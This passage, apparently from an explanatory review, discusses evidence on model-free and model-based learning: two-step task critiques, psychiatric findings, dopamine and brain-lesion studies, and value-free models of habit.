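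In this version, however, the model-free learner also showed the interaction, even though it never used information about transitions. Suppose X is currently the more rewarding state, so A is the better choice. When the learner chooses A, 80% of trials end in either a reward after a common transition or no reward after a rare one, compared with 20% when it chooses B. The learner usually has a strong preference for A already when it chooses A, and is usually unsure when it chooses B. Trials that end in those two ways are therefore mostly ones on which the learner strongly preferred its choice beforehand, and it tends to repeat such choices whatever happens.

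Akam and colleagues confirmed that a correction proposed earlier solves this problem. It adds a regression term for whether the person had made the currently better choice. With this term, the false interaction disappeared in the model-free learner and a real one remained in the planner. They also found that the original task produces only a very small false interaction, and did not think this cast doubt on the existing human studies.

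The correction does not rule out a kind of model-free learner that treats the end of one trial as a cue for the next. After a reward in X it chooses A, and after a reward in Y it chooses B. After no reward it does the opposite. A learner can discover this rule by trial and error, without predicting where A or B leads. Akam and colleagues describe this strategy as essentially a fixed stimulus-response habit, yet it passes the corrected test for model-based control. Researchers can distinguish it from planning only because its choices depend on the last trial alone, whereas a planner's choices also reflect earlier rewards. Another learner keeps a running estimate of which state is currently more rewarding and responds to that estimate in a fixed way, so its choices resemble a planner's over many trials. Akam and colleagues could distinguish this learner from a planner only by comparing how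 well different models fitted the data.

This matters more for animals that practise for weeks than for people who play a few hundred trials after hearing how the task works, because the animals have more opportunity to learn such rules. In the original task, a reward in X is also only a weak sign that A is the better choice.

Changing the payoffs can also alter how a planner behaves. Suppose every option in X and Y pays 80% of the time, so that both states come to be worth 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.5, a reward after A's common transition raises X to 0.9, putting it 0.1 ahead of Y. No reward after A's rare transition lowers Y to 0.4, putting X 0.4 ahead. The planner is then more likely to repeat A after a rare failure than after a common success. Feher da Silva and Hare showed that a planner's coefficients obey

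b₂ = (1 − V(X) − V(Y))b₃

where V(X) and V(Y) are the values of the better options in the two states. The effect of transition vanishes only when these values add up to 1. Someone who expected planners to show the interaction alone would misread the results of such a version, so Feher da Silva and Hare advise simulating both kinds of learner on any new design before collecting data.

### Planners with the wrong idea of the task

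These criticisms mostly concern the evidence for planning. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) instead challenge the evidence for model-free learning. They argue that people who plan but misunderstand the task can show the effect of reward that researchers attribute to cached values.

Feher da Silva and Hare presented their early results on a 2018 poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*. A later essay with the same title explains how the work began. The researchers had set out to study habits, but neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain their participants' behavior, and they concluded that the participants had misunderstood the task. So they rewrote the instructions as a story. In one version, a magic carpet takes a musician to one of two mountains, and the story explains why it sometimes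 lands on the wrong one. Another version uses spaceships.

The transition and reward probabilities were the same as in the original task, but the median w was 0.76 with the carpet story and 0.79 with the spaceship story. The median was 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 in a later one by Kool and colleagues with 206 people. The two story groups had only 45 people in total, and the comparison is across separate experiments, so some of the difference could have causes other than the stories.

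Feher da Silva and Hare simulated planners with wrong beliefs to show how a misunderstanding could look like model-free learning. One kind used a learning rate of 0.8 after common transitions and 0.2 after rare ones, much as a person might dismiss a rare transition as a fluke. Suppose X and Y both start at 0.5 and this planner chooses A. A reward after the common transition raises X to 0.9 and gives A an advantage of 0.16 over B. A reward after the rare transition raises Y to 0.6 and gives B an advantage of 0.04. The two effects do not cancel out, so on average a reward makes the planner more likely to repeat A. The standard analysis therefore finds an effect of reward and classifies the planner as a mixture of model-based and model-free, although the planner has no cached value for A.

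One of the spaceship results suggests that people do make such mistakes. Some first-stage screens in that version looked different but meant the same thing, and reward had about as large an effect when the next trial showed a different but equivalent screen as when it showed the same screen again. A cached value tied to a particular picture should not transfer to another picture.

Better instructions do not always remove the effect of reward. Fifty-nine students in Madrid played the magic carpet version with the improved instructions, and their choices still looked like a mixture of model-free and model-based learning. Excluding the six who answered questions about the rules incorrectly made no meaningful difference. In a second group of 59, each option stayed in the same place on the screen, so each picture always required the same movement. Reward had a slightly larger effect in this group,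 which fits the idea that reward partly strengthens links between pictures and movements. The evidence for the larger effect was weak (p = 0.039 on a one-sided test), and w hardly differed between the groups.

### Playing without instructions

In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) studied what people do when nobody explains the task. Participants saw four circles on a screen, chose one of two by pressing an arrow key, and then pressed another key for whichever side circle lit up. The probabilities were much like those in Akam and colleagues' simpler version. Everyone played four sessions of 300 trials in one day, and the researchers explained the task to some participants just before the last session.

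In the first session, 67 healthy volunteers were much more likely to repeat a choice after a reward, and whether the transition had been common or rare had no reliable effect on this. They pressed the second key in about 400 milliseconds after a common transition and 514 milliseconds after a rare one, so they had learned to prepare for the usual state but weren't using that knowledge to choose. By the third session, only 10 of the 67 showed significant evidence of model-based learning. Slowing the task down did not seem to help, since only 3 of the 20 people who played a slower version did.

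An explanation of the task increased model-based learning much more than experience did. Among people who had shown no model-based learning by the third session, 21 of the 41 who heard the explanation showed it in the fourth, compared with 1 of the 16 who didn't hear the explanation.

This result confirms that instructions strongly affect how much people plan, as Hare and Feher da Silva had argued. But it is also evidence that the model-free pattern doesn't come only from misunderstanding the task, because Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues tested three models of planners with wrong beliefs, and all three fitted the uninstructed choices worse than the standard models did. Other wrong beliefs might fit better. People might also follow a deliberate rule of repeating whatever was just rewarded, which would look model-free without being habitual in the ordinary sense. *Hierarchical Action Control*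 suggested that animals may select whole sequences of actions, and *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* considers this alternative for the two-step task. Someone who wins after two particular key presses may repeat both, whatever state the first one leads to.

### Practice and reliability

If the model-free part of behaviour in this task were habit, practice should strengthen it. Daw and colleagues found no trend towards habit over 201 trials, but they had designed the task to keep the balance steady by constantly changing the rewards, which should favour planning. *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* suggests that longer training does not produce such a trend either. In Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues' experiment, practice made healthy people slightly more model-based. Akam and colleagues mention a report that apparently model-based choices become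 automatic after extended training, and they suggest that people may by then be using a rule like the ones in their simulations. If so, the habit that develops with practice would appear in the data as model-based control.

Researchers also use w to compare individuals, which requires a more precise measurement than comparing group averages. One check is to simulate people with known values of w, fit the model to their choices and see whether it recovers those values. Ebrahimi, Musial and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, found a correlation of 0.82 between the true and recovered values, so the estimates captured about two-thirds of the variation. This is a best case, because the simulated people learn as the model assumes. The check also doesn't test whether a real person would get a similar score a month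 later. *Improving the reliability of model-based decision-making estimates in the two-stage decision task* uses how long people take to choose, as well as what they choose, to try to get more information from each trial.

Noisy measurement weakens the observed correlation between two variables. If random error accounted for half of the variation in w and a tenth of the variation in a symptom score, a true correlation of −0.12 would appear as about −0.08.

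### Compulsivity

The best-known psychiatric result is about that size. In 2016 Gillan and colleagues gave the task online to about 1,400 people, who also completed questionnaires on a wide range of psychiatric symptoms. The researchers reduced the answers to a few dimensions, one of which combined compulsive behaviour with intrusive thoughts. People who scored higher on it were less model-based. Kastner, Yokota and colleagues (2026) refitted the data in *The choice-wide behavioral association study* and found a correlation of −0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people.

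Kastner and colleagues then examined the choices without assuming any theory of learning. They counted how often each person made each of the 408 possible sequences of up to four choices, and found 31 sequences whose frequency was associated with compulsivity after correcting for the number of tests. The sequences that more compulsive people made more often typically involved winning after a common transition and then switching to the other first-stage option. Neither a planner nor a model-free learner should do this, because if A has just led to X as usual and X has led to a reward, both have more reason to choose A again.

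The standard mixture model did not reproduce this pattern accurately. In choices simulated from it, compulsivity was also associated with switching after an unrewarded common transition, which was not true of the real participants. So Kastner and colleagues ran 50 further simulations in which people differed only in how often they switched after a rewarded common transition, not in how much they planned. When they fitted the mixture model to these choices, compulsivity was again significantly related to lower model-based control in 86% of the simulations.

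The original correlation could therefore have arisen even if compulsive people plan as much as anyone else. Kastner and colleagues leave open why compulsive people make these switches. The cause could be something other than habit, such as inattention or a wish to keep exploring.

### Weak planning or strong habits?

Even if a group really is less model-based, it may not have stronger habits, because w measures only the balance between model-based and model-free influences. Multiplying w and 1 − w by β gives the separate strengths of the model-based and model-free influences.

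| Person | Model-based strength | Model-free strength | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |

Persons 2 and 3 have the same w, but Person 2 plans less than Person 1, while Person 3 relies more on cached values than Person 1 does. To tell them apart, researchers must estimate the model-based and model-free strengths separately, or examine both the effect of reward and its interaction with transition type. When they do, they find psychiatric differences mostly in the model-based part.

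For example, *Exploring Habits in Anorexia Nervosa* (Foerde, 2025) reviews an experiment in which patients with anorexia played for money and for food, before and after treatment. They were less model-based than healthy people in every case, but no more model-free. In a later experiment, adolescents who mainly restricted their eating were less model-based when they could lose money, while their model-free learning was weaker for losses and stronger for gains. Adolescents who also binged and purged did not differ reliably from healthy ones, although in the earlier experiment the patients who binged and purged had shown the larger deficit. Foerde also found that most devaluation experiments show no difference between people with anorexia and others.

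The evidence on gambling is similar. Van Timmeren and Clark (2026) found six studies that used the two-step task, in *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* In three of them, people with gambling problems were less model-based than others, but there was little sign that they were more model-free. In one study, 30 regular slot machine players did the task in a casino and a café, and were more model-based in the casino. A virtual-reality study found the same in people with and without gambling problems. If gambling were mainly a habit triggered by its surroundings, a casino should instead make gamblers plan less.

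In obsessive-compulsive disorder, the difficulty may be in learning how the task works. In Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues' experiment, healthy people showed more signs of planning by the third uninstructed session, while 46 people with the disorder did not (p = 0.015 for the difference between the groups). After the researchers explained the task, model-based control increased by a similar amount in both groups, so the patients could evidently use a world model when given one. The difficulty may not be specific to the disorder, because 49 people with depression or anxiety also showed no reliable improvement before the explanation.

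Most studies have found no difference in model-based control between people with and without a drinking problem. Ebrahimi and colleagues asked whether planning in the task predicts control over drinking in daily life. They tested 67 people with alcohol use disorder, then had them report their drinking and their intentions by smartphone for up to a year. The severity of the disorder was unrelated to w. People with a higher w intended to cut down no more often than others, but they were more successful when they intended to (p = 0.001). On days when people meant to drink less than usual, the statistical model predicted 2.5 grams of alcohol for the person with the highest w and 8.4 grams for the person with the lowest. Most of this effect came from people not drinking at all on those days.

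This is some of the better evidence that w measures something relevant outside the laboratory, and the result held after the researchers accounted for working memory and reasoning. But it concerns people's ability to act on an intention and doesn't directly measure the strength of a drinking habit. Ebrahimi and colleagues make the same distinction and recommend devaluation and similar tests for studying habits.

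A more direct way to find out whether model-free learning in this task reflects habit is to give the same people a devaluation test. Van Timmeren and Clark cite three studies that did this, published between 2014 and 2016, and in all of them people who were less sensitive to devaluation were also less model-based. In the 2015 study, by Gillan and colleagues, the strength of model-free learning did not predict how people did on the devaluation test. If cached values produced the habits that devaluation tests detect, people with stronger model-free learning should have been more likely to keep responding for the devalued outcome. The two tests seem to agree about goal-directed control, but part of that agreement could come from differences in how well people understood the instructions or how hard they tried, which affect performance on both tests.

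## What brain signals show about the two kinds of learning

Several learning methods can produce the same choices, so researchers have also looked in the brain for the signals that each method needs. A model-free learner needs reward prediction errors to correct its cached values, while a model-based learner needs to correct its knowledge of which states follow which actions. If the brain contains two separate learners, these corrections should involve different brain areas, and disrupting one learner should leave the other working.

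### Dopamine and reward prediction errors

Certain neurons in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine in the striatum and elsewhere. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague proposed that brief changes in these neurons' activity act as reward prediction errors. The review *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* describes the pattern behind this idea. An unexpected reward produces a burst of activity. If a light or tone reliably comes before the reward, the burst gradually moves from the reward to that cue. If the reward then fails to arrive, activity drops shortly after it was due.

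The update rule for cached values produces the same pattern. Suppose a tone comes at unpredictable times and a reward of 1 always follows it. With no discounting, the prediction errors are:

| Moment | Before learning | After learning | After learning, if no reward comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Time when reward is due | 1 | 0 | −1 |

After learning, the tone has a value of 1. Nothing predicts the tone itself, so its arrival raises the expected reward from 0 to 1. The reward then matches the prediction and causes no error.

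This close match between an algorithm and recorded neurons made dopamine the main neural evidence for model-free learning. But the match shows only that the neurons respond to the difference between actual and expected reward, not where the expectation comes from. A planner that knew reward follows the tone would also expect a reward of 1 and have the same prediction errors. To tell model-free learning from planning, researchers need tasks in which cached and computed values differ.

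### Separate errors for states and rewards

A model-based learner can learn which states follow which actions from state prediction errors. If the learner thought it would reach the new state with probability T, the error is 1 − T, and the update is

T ← T + η(1 − T)

where η is a learning rate. The learner lowers the probabilities of the other states so that the total stays at 1. With η = 0.2, reaching a state that had a probability of 0.7 gives an error of 0.3 and raises T to 0.76. Reaching a state that had a probability of 0.3 gives a larger error, 0.7. Reward plays no part in this.

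In *States versus Rewards* (2010), Gläscher, Daw and colleagues looked for both kinds of error with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. Eighteen people moved through a sequence of abstract images by pressing buttons. For the first 80 trials, the computer told them which button to press, and they earned nothing. They then learned that the three final images paid 0, 10 and 25 cents, and chose freely for another 80 trials. On the first free choice, when a purely model-free learner would have had to guess, 13 of the 18 picked the better button (p < 0.05, one-sided test).

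State prediction errors correlated with activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, and around the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobes. Reward prediction errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, where the researchers found no sign of state prediction errors. The frontal and right parietal signals were present even in the first session, before there were any rewards. This is good evidence that people learn about states separately from rewards, though part of the activity could be a general response to surprise. When Gläscher and colleagues compared the response to state prediction errors with the response to the size of reward prediction errors, whether positive or negative, only the right parietal area responded clearly more to state prediction errors.

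A mixture of model-based and model-free values fitted people's choices best, with the weight on model-based values starting at 0.63 and halving about every eight trials. The 2005 theory predicts this shift toward model-free control when rewards stay the same. But if model-free control is habit, these people formed habits within minutes, which is hard to reconcile with devaluation experiments in which three days of practice produced no more habit than one day.

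### A mixed signal in the ventral striatum

In 2011, Daw and colleagues used the two-step task to test whether reward prediction errors in the ventral striatum are purely model-free. After the win following a rare transition in the earlier example, option B has a cached value of 0.38 and a model-based value of 0.66, and state Y is worth 0.6. If the participant now chooses B and reaches Y, the model-free error is 0.6 − 0.38 = 0.22. The model-based error is 0.6 − 0.66 = −0.06, which means the outcome is slightly worse than predicted.

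The researchers modelled brain activity as following

δ_MF + c(δ_MB − δ_MF)

where δ_MF is the model-free error, δ_MB is the error relative to the model-based prediction, and c would be 0 if the signal were purely model-free. They had expected 0, but c was reliably positive on both sides of the brain. It was also larger in people whose choices were more model-based, although this relationship accounted for only 28% of the variation among 17 people (p = 0.027).

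In a simpler analysis, activity at the start of a trial depended on whether the same choice had brought a reward last time, as model-free learning predicts. Whether the previous transition had been common or rare made no reliable difference on average (p > 0.4), but this effect was larger in people who made more model-based choices. This analysis therefore supports a link between activity and individual strategy, but not a model-based signal in the group as a whole.

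Such a model-based signal is puzzling because a planner computes long-run values afresh and doesn't need it. Daw and colleagues suggested that the planner's predictions help train the model-free learner, which could then make the same choices without planning. The idea resembles Dyna, except that the training happens during real rather than simulated experience. If this is right, cached values partly contain the results of planning, and the two learners are not independent.

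Blood-oxygen measurements in the striatum cannot show that dopamine carries this mixed signal, because they also depend on input from the cortex and on local activity. Either could produce the model-based part.

### Looking ahead at the moment of choice

A person's choices can draw on a world model even if she isn't planning when she makes them, as with Dyna. In an experiment published in 2015, researchers at New York University and Columbia University looked for planning at the moment of choice. Twenty people began each trial by choosing between two faces or two tools. One face and one tool always led to pictures of scenes, and the other face and tool always led to pictures of body parts. As in the spaceship game, a planner could use what it learned after choosing a face to make the next choice between tools.

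Scenes and body parts activate different areas of the visual cortex, so the researchers could look for signs that people were thinking about one or the other before seeing it. On 68 trials, grey boxes replaced the second set of pictures, so the pictures themselves could not cause this activity. People who made more model-based choices had more activity in the area for the category they had chosen, relative to the area for the category they had not chosen (p = 0.036). They also had weaker model-free prediction errors in the putamen, part of the striatum (p = 0.008).

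These results fit the idea that people plan by imagining what comes next. But they could also choose in another way and then imagine the result, and a correlation across 20 people cannot show whether the choice or the imagining came first.

### Learning about events that bring no reward

Animal experiments can measure dopamine directly and test the effects of changing it. Many use sensory preconditioning, in which an animal first experiences two neutral cues in sequence, such as a tone and then a click. Later, food follows the click. If the animal now looks for food when it hears the tone, it must be using a link between the tone and the click, because food has never followed the tone. *Preconditioned cues have no value* explains that researchers use this procedure to separate such model-based behaviour from behaviour that depends on cached value.

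In 2017, researchers in Baltimore and Princeton tested whether dopamine can help rats link one cue to another. The rats first learned that cue A came before cue X. Then A appeared together with a new cue, C, again followed by X. Since A already predicted X, rats would normally learn little about C. But the researchers had altered the rats' dopamine neurons so that light would activate them, and they switched on the light for two seconds as X began. After X had come to predict food, these rats, unlike control rats, looked for food more often during C than during a comparison cue trained without the stimulation (p = 0.006).

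The researchers then gave five of the stimulated rats an aversion to the food, and these rats responded less to C than five others (p = 0.031). This suggests that the rats expected the food itself when C appeared. In a second experiment, silencing dopamine neurons at the transition between two neutral cues prevented rats from learning the link between them.

*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports two tests of the objection that the stimulation might simply have made the cue valuable. In the first, brief dopamine activity helped rats link a cue with what followed, but did not make the cue reinforce other behaviour, as a valuable cue should. The second used the fact that rats respond less to a preconditioned cue after 48 pairings than after the usual 12. Stimulating dopamine over many pairings should increase responding if dopamine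 adds value, but should speed up this overlearning and reduce responding if dopamine strengthens the link between cues. The results favoured a stronger link over added value.

Artificial stimulation may not match what dopamine neurons normally do, so evidence from natural activity also matters. *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships* (Roughley, Marcus and Killcross, 2021) reports that blocking dopamine's effects with drugs weakened learning about pairs of neutral cues, in a version of the procedure that used a mild shock instead of food. However, the drugs acted throughout the body, so the result does not show whether this learning depends on brief bursts of dopamine or on its general level.

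Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine bursts in the striatum of 14 rats. Cue A came before cue B, and cue C before cue D, with no food. At first every cue produced a burst. The bursts shrank with repetition, but those for B and D, which the rats could predict, shrank faster and further. In five other rats, the researchers reversed the order of the cues after training. B and D now came without warning, and their bursts returned immediately. The rats had experienced all four cues equally often, so loss of novelty alone cannot explain the difference.

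The same two areas also showed ordinary reward prediction errors when food was involved. These results conflict with a simple reading of Gläscher and colleagues' result, that only cortical areas respond to errors about states. Dopamine responses to neutral events may be too small for a scanner to detect, or people and rats may differ. Either way, a dopamine response in the striatum is no longer good evidence that an animal is learning cached values.

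### Inferring which port pays

Dopamine can also reflect what an animal has inferred. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, trained 18 mice on a two-step task. A mouse chose left or right, which led to an upper or lower port. Each choice led to its usual port on 80% of trials. In some periods the upper port gave a reward 80% of the time and the lower port 20%. In others these probabilities were reversed, or both were 50%.

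A mouse that understood this arrangement could learn about both ports from one reward. Suppose it ignores the 50% periods and starts by thinking that either port is equally likely to be better. After a reward at the upper port, the probability that the upper port is better rises to 0.8. The upper port's value becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the lower port's value falls from 0.5 to 0.32. An ordinary model-based learner would leave the lower port's value at 0.5, because it has learned nothing new about that port.

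A planner fitted the mice's choices about as well as a learner that infers which port is better and then responds in a fixed, habit-like way, so the choices could not show which method the mice used. Akam and colleagues had warned about this kind of alternative. But the dopamine recordings supported inference. After a reward at one port, the dopamine response was smaller if the next trial led to the other port. *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* (2018) and *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* (2024) report similar signs of inference in the dopamine signals of mice doing other tasks.

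Blanco-Pozo and colleagues then activated dopamine neurons in seven mice. When they did this just after a mouse chose left or right, the mouse was more likely to repeat that choice (p = 0.008). When they did it as the mouse learned whether it had won, there was no reliable effect on the next choice, even though dopamine normally changes most at this moment. The data were about 21 times more probable under the assumption that this stimulation had no effect than under the assumption that it acted like a reward. Inhibiting the neurons at the same moment also made no difference, although the same inhibition discouraged an action in a simpler test.

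Rewards therefore seem to have changed the mice's choices mainly as information about the ports. The dopamine response still looked like a reward prediction error, so a signal can have the right form for model-free learning without driving the choices that researchers use to measure that learning. However, these mice had trained extensively, and dopamine may matter more while an animal is first learning a task.

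To show how this could work, the researchers built an artificial neural network with two parts. One part, representing the prefrontal cortex, learned to predict the next observation. The other, representing the striatum and connected areas, used reward prediction errors to learn what to do. After training, with all its connections fixed, the network still adjusted its choices to recent rewards because its ongoing activity tracked which port was better. It repeated choices that won after a common transition or lost after a rare one, as a planner would, but it did not predict where a choice would lead before making it.

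### Dopamine for repeated actions

Dopamine may not carry reward prediction errors in every part of the striatum. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, studied the tail of the striatum, an area at the back. Their mice heard a set of tones and went to a port on one side if the tones were mostly high and on the other side if they were mostly low.

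In the ventral striatum, dopamine responded strongly to reward. In the tail of the striatum, it hardly responded to reward but rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording. The researchers argue that the signal in the tail is an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly the situation predicted that action. If a sound predicts a left turn with a probability of 0.5, turning left gives an error of 0.5. After practice has raised the probability to 0.9, the error is only 0.1, regardless of how much reward the turn earns.

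The response shrank as the mice learned, and changes in their speed and turning did not fully account for this. It grew again when a new sound replaced a familiar one, even though the mice made the same movement (p = 0.01). It did not change reliably when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. These comparisons used six to nine mice, but together the results are hard to explain as a response to movement or reward alone.

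Activating dopamine in the tail during a choice gradually made the mice more likely to choose that side in response to the sounds. Activating it when the outcome arrived had no such effect. The mice also did not come to prefer a place where they received the stimulation. The dopamine therefore seemed to strengthen the link between sound and movement without acting as a reward.

A learner with only this signal could not have mastered the task, because it would repeat its past choices, and the mice chose at random at first. In Greenstreet and colleagues' simulations, reward prediction errors first make the correct action more common, and action prediction errors then strengthen it through repetition. The experiments fit this sequence, since inhibiting neurons in the tail had little effect early in training but an increasing effect once the mice chose correctly more than about 65% of the time.

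This suggests that a habit could be stored as a link from situation to action, without a value. Reward would matter because it gets the animal to repeat the action, much as in Thorndike's law of exercise. Such a link could also outlast the reward. Greenstreet and colleagues cite associations in the corresponding area of the primate brain that lasted more than 100 days without reinforcement. A cached value, by contrast, should fall whenever the animal acts and gets no reward.

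Greenstreet and colleagues did not include a devaluation test, so their experiments do not show that the mice's choices were habits. The tail of the striatum is also a different area from the dorsolateral striatum, where damage or inhibition restores sensitivity to devaluation. Movement produces dopamine responses in the dorsolateral striatum too, and the researchers propose that these may also be action prediction errors. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail responds to threats such as air puffs, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw such responses in their mice. Separate groups of neurons may carry the threat responses and the action prediction errors.

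One proposal is that reward prediction errors drive goal-directed learning while action prediction errors drive habits. This almost reverses the usual account, in which reward prediction errors produce habits. But the part of the proposed model that learns from reward is itself model-free, so it would also fail a devaluation test. A full account would still need a separate source of goal-directed control.

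### Damage to areas involved in planning

If planning has its own brain areas, damage to them should reduce planning and leave model-free learning intact. Vikbladh, Meager and colleagues tested this in *Hippocampal Contributions to Model-Based Planning and Spatial Memory* (2019) with 19 people with epilepsy. Surgeons had removed the front of one temporal lobe from each person, including on average more than half of the hippocampus on that side. The hippocampus is important for memory and navigation, so it was a natural candidate for the location of Tolman's cognitive map.

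In the two-step task, the patients relied less on model-based learning and more on model-free learning than 19 healthy people did (p = 0.043 for the difference in balance). The deficit was related to how much of the right hippocampus was missing, even after the researchers accounted for the total tissue removed. The patients were also worse at remembering locations relative to the boundaries of a virtual arena. In healthy people, performance on the two tasks was positively correlated, which suggests a shared mechanism. The evidence is modest because several of the p-values were close to 0.05 and the surgery also removed neighbouring cortex.

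Miller, Botvinick and Brody reported in 2017 that disrupting the hippocampus also impaired planning in rats doing a two-step task. Vikbladh and colleagues, citing Akam and colleagues' warning about heavily trained animals, point out that these rats may only have seemed to plan. They also note that hippocampal damage has almost no effect on rats in devaluation and contingency tests. The two main ways of measuring goal-directed control therefore seem to depend on partly different brain areas, which is a problem for the idea of a single model-based system.

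Choosing and learning may also use different signals. In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022) recorded and disrupted activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the base of the frontal lobes, while rats did a similar task. The rats appeared to plan, but the expected values in this area helped another part of the brain learn from the outcome rather than directly driving the rats' choices. As in Daw and colleagues' proposal about the striatum, a prediction can be useful for learning even if it does not determine the current choice.

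The brain partly separates the two kinds of learning, but the evidence does not support a clean division into a model-free dopamine system and a model-based cortical one. Dopamine contributes to learning about rewards, neutral events and actions, and what an animal learns probably depends on which brain area receives the dopamine.

Brain damage can also affect some parts of planning separately from others. Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, studied ten people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner surface of the frontal lobes. These patients played a board game against a computer, trying to get four pieces in a row on a grid of 36 squares. They played worse than eight patients with damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people. The researchers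 fitted each person's moves with a model that searches through possible future moves. According to this model, the patients with ventromedial damage looked fewer moves ahead and more often overlooked important patterns on the board.

The two-step task did not reveal this problem. On it, 30 people with ventromedial damage performed no differently from the two comparison groups, but all three groups showed little sign of planning. All of them slowed down after rare transitions, so they had learned something about how the task worked but made little use of it when choosing. A low model-based score would therefore not have shown whether a person was unable to plan or just wasn't planning in this task. In the board game, the patients still planned, but less far ahead, which is easier to explain if planning varies in depth than if it either works or doesn't.

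## Habits without values and the evidence from fitted models

In the 2005 theory, a habit depends on a cached value. Psychologists have traditionally defined a habit more simply, as a response that a situation triggers whether or not the animal expects anything from it. *Theory-based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction* (2021) traces the disagreement to Thorndike's two laws. Value-based theories follow his law of effect, while value-free theories follow his law of exercise, in which repetition alone forms habits.

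A cached value is an expectation of reward, though it doesn't record which outcome an action brings. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that habits need not involve any such expectation. They also point out that lesions separate habits from goal-directed actions fairly cleanly, whereas model-based and model-free signals overlap, as they did in the ventral striatum during the two-step task.

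### Strength from repetition

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig turned the value-free view into a model in 2019. Each action has a habit strength H in each situation, which changes as follows:

H ← H + α_H(a − H)

Here a is 1 if the agent has just taken that action and 0 otherwise, and α_H is a learning rate. Reward does not appear in the equation. Alongside the habits, a goal-directed controller learns what each action leads to and chooses by value. According to *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024), arbitration in the model favours whichever system distinguishes more sharply between the available actions.

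In a simplified example, a rat can press a lever, which brings food with a probability of 0.7, or rest, which brings none, so the two actions differ by 0.7 in expected food. With α_H = 0.01 and both habit strengths starting at 0, a rat that presses every time has a habit strength for pressing of 0.63 after 100 presses and 0.99 after 500, while the strength for resting stays at 0. If the system with the larger difference between the two actions takes control, the habit system takes over at the 120th press. The rat therefore stops pressing if the food is devalued after 100 presses, but not if it is devalued after 500.

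The model also reproduces the effect of reward schedules. On an interval schedule, which *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network* compares to checking a mailbox, pressing makes less difference to reward. If that difference were only 0.3, the habit would take over at the 36th press. The 2005 theory had trouble explaining the schedule effect. But the model's explanation comes from the goal-directed controller and the arbitration rule, so a theory with cached values could include both and explain the effect equally well.

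The two kinds of habit differ more clearly when an action stops being rewarded. An unrewarded press lowers a cached value but raises a habit strength. In the example, the 101st press raises it from 0.634 to 0.638 even if no reward follows. This fits the overtrained mice that kept pressing for an hour although each press delayed their drink. But this rule alone would make a rat press forever. Rats eventually stop when food no longer comes, so the goal-directed controller must somehow regain control.

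It must also start the habit, as learning from reward did in Greenstreet and colleagues' simulations. The action prediction errors they found in the tail of the striatum have the same form as the term a − H.

### A head start for the practised response

Zhang and colleagues also treat habits as value-free, but their account does not include arbitration. They argue that there is little evidence for an arbitrator in the brain, and that arbitration theories get decision times wrong because they predict either that habitual and goal-directed choices take equally long or that choices suddenly jump from slow to fast.

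In their model, a preference for each action builds up over time, and the agent takes the first action whose preference reaches a threshold. Goals affect how fast a preference grows, and habit strength sets its starting level.

Suppose the threshold is 1 and the food has lost its value. The preference for resting starts at 0 and grows by 0.1 per step, so it reaches the threshold in 10 steps. Pressing keeps a weak attraction and grows by 0.05 per step. After moderate training it starts at 0.2 and would need 16 steps, so the rat rests. After long training it starts at 0.8 and needs only 4, so the rat presses before its current goals have had much influence. (This leaves out the randomness and the competition between actions in the full model.)

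In simulations, the model reproduced patterns of choices and decision times from one-action and two-action devaluation experiments, and from a task where the better option changes. A head start would also explain why participants in Hardwick and colleagues' study made their old responses mainly when hurried.

### Sequences that run to the end

A habit may also consist of more than one response. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, propose that practice joins actions into sequences that run from start to finish without feedback from each step. In their example, deciding to eat at a restaurant across the road sets off a practised routine of walking to the crossing, looking left and crossing. Goal-directed control returns when the person chooses from the menu.

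In this theory, the goal-directed system chooses between single actions and whole sequences, so the brain needs no arbitrator.

Dezfouli and Balleine tested whether action sequences could explain the effect of reward in the two-step task. In their version, participants used the same two keys for both choices, and the first choice led to one of two slot machines. Someone who wins after pressing left and then right may repeat both presses as a sequence, and the first press will then look model-free.

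Her second press can show whether she is relying on cached values or running a fixed sequence of left then right. Suppose she presses left again but arrives at the other slot machine. If she is running the sequence, she will press right anyway, even though a cached value for pressing right at the machine she reached before gives her no reason to press right at this one.

Fifteen people each completed 270 trials. When a trial led to a different machine than the previous trial had, they tended to repeat the second key press if they had won the previous trial and had repeated the first press (p < 0.008 for this interaction). Winning alone had no reliable effect, so people were not simply carrying a key's value over to the other machine. Simulations with action sequences reproduced the pattern, but those with the usual mixture of cached and computed values did not.

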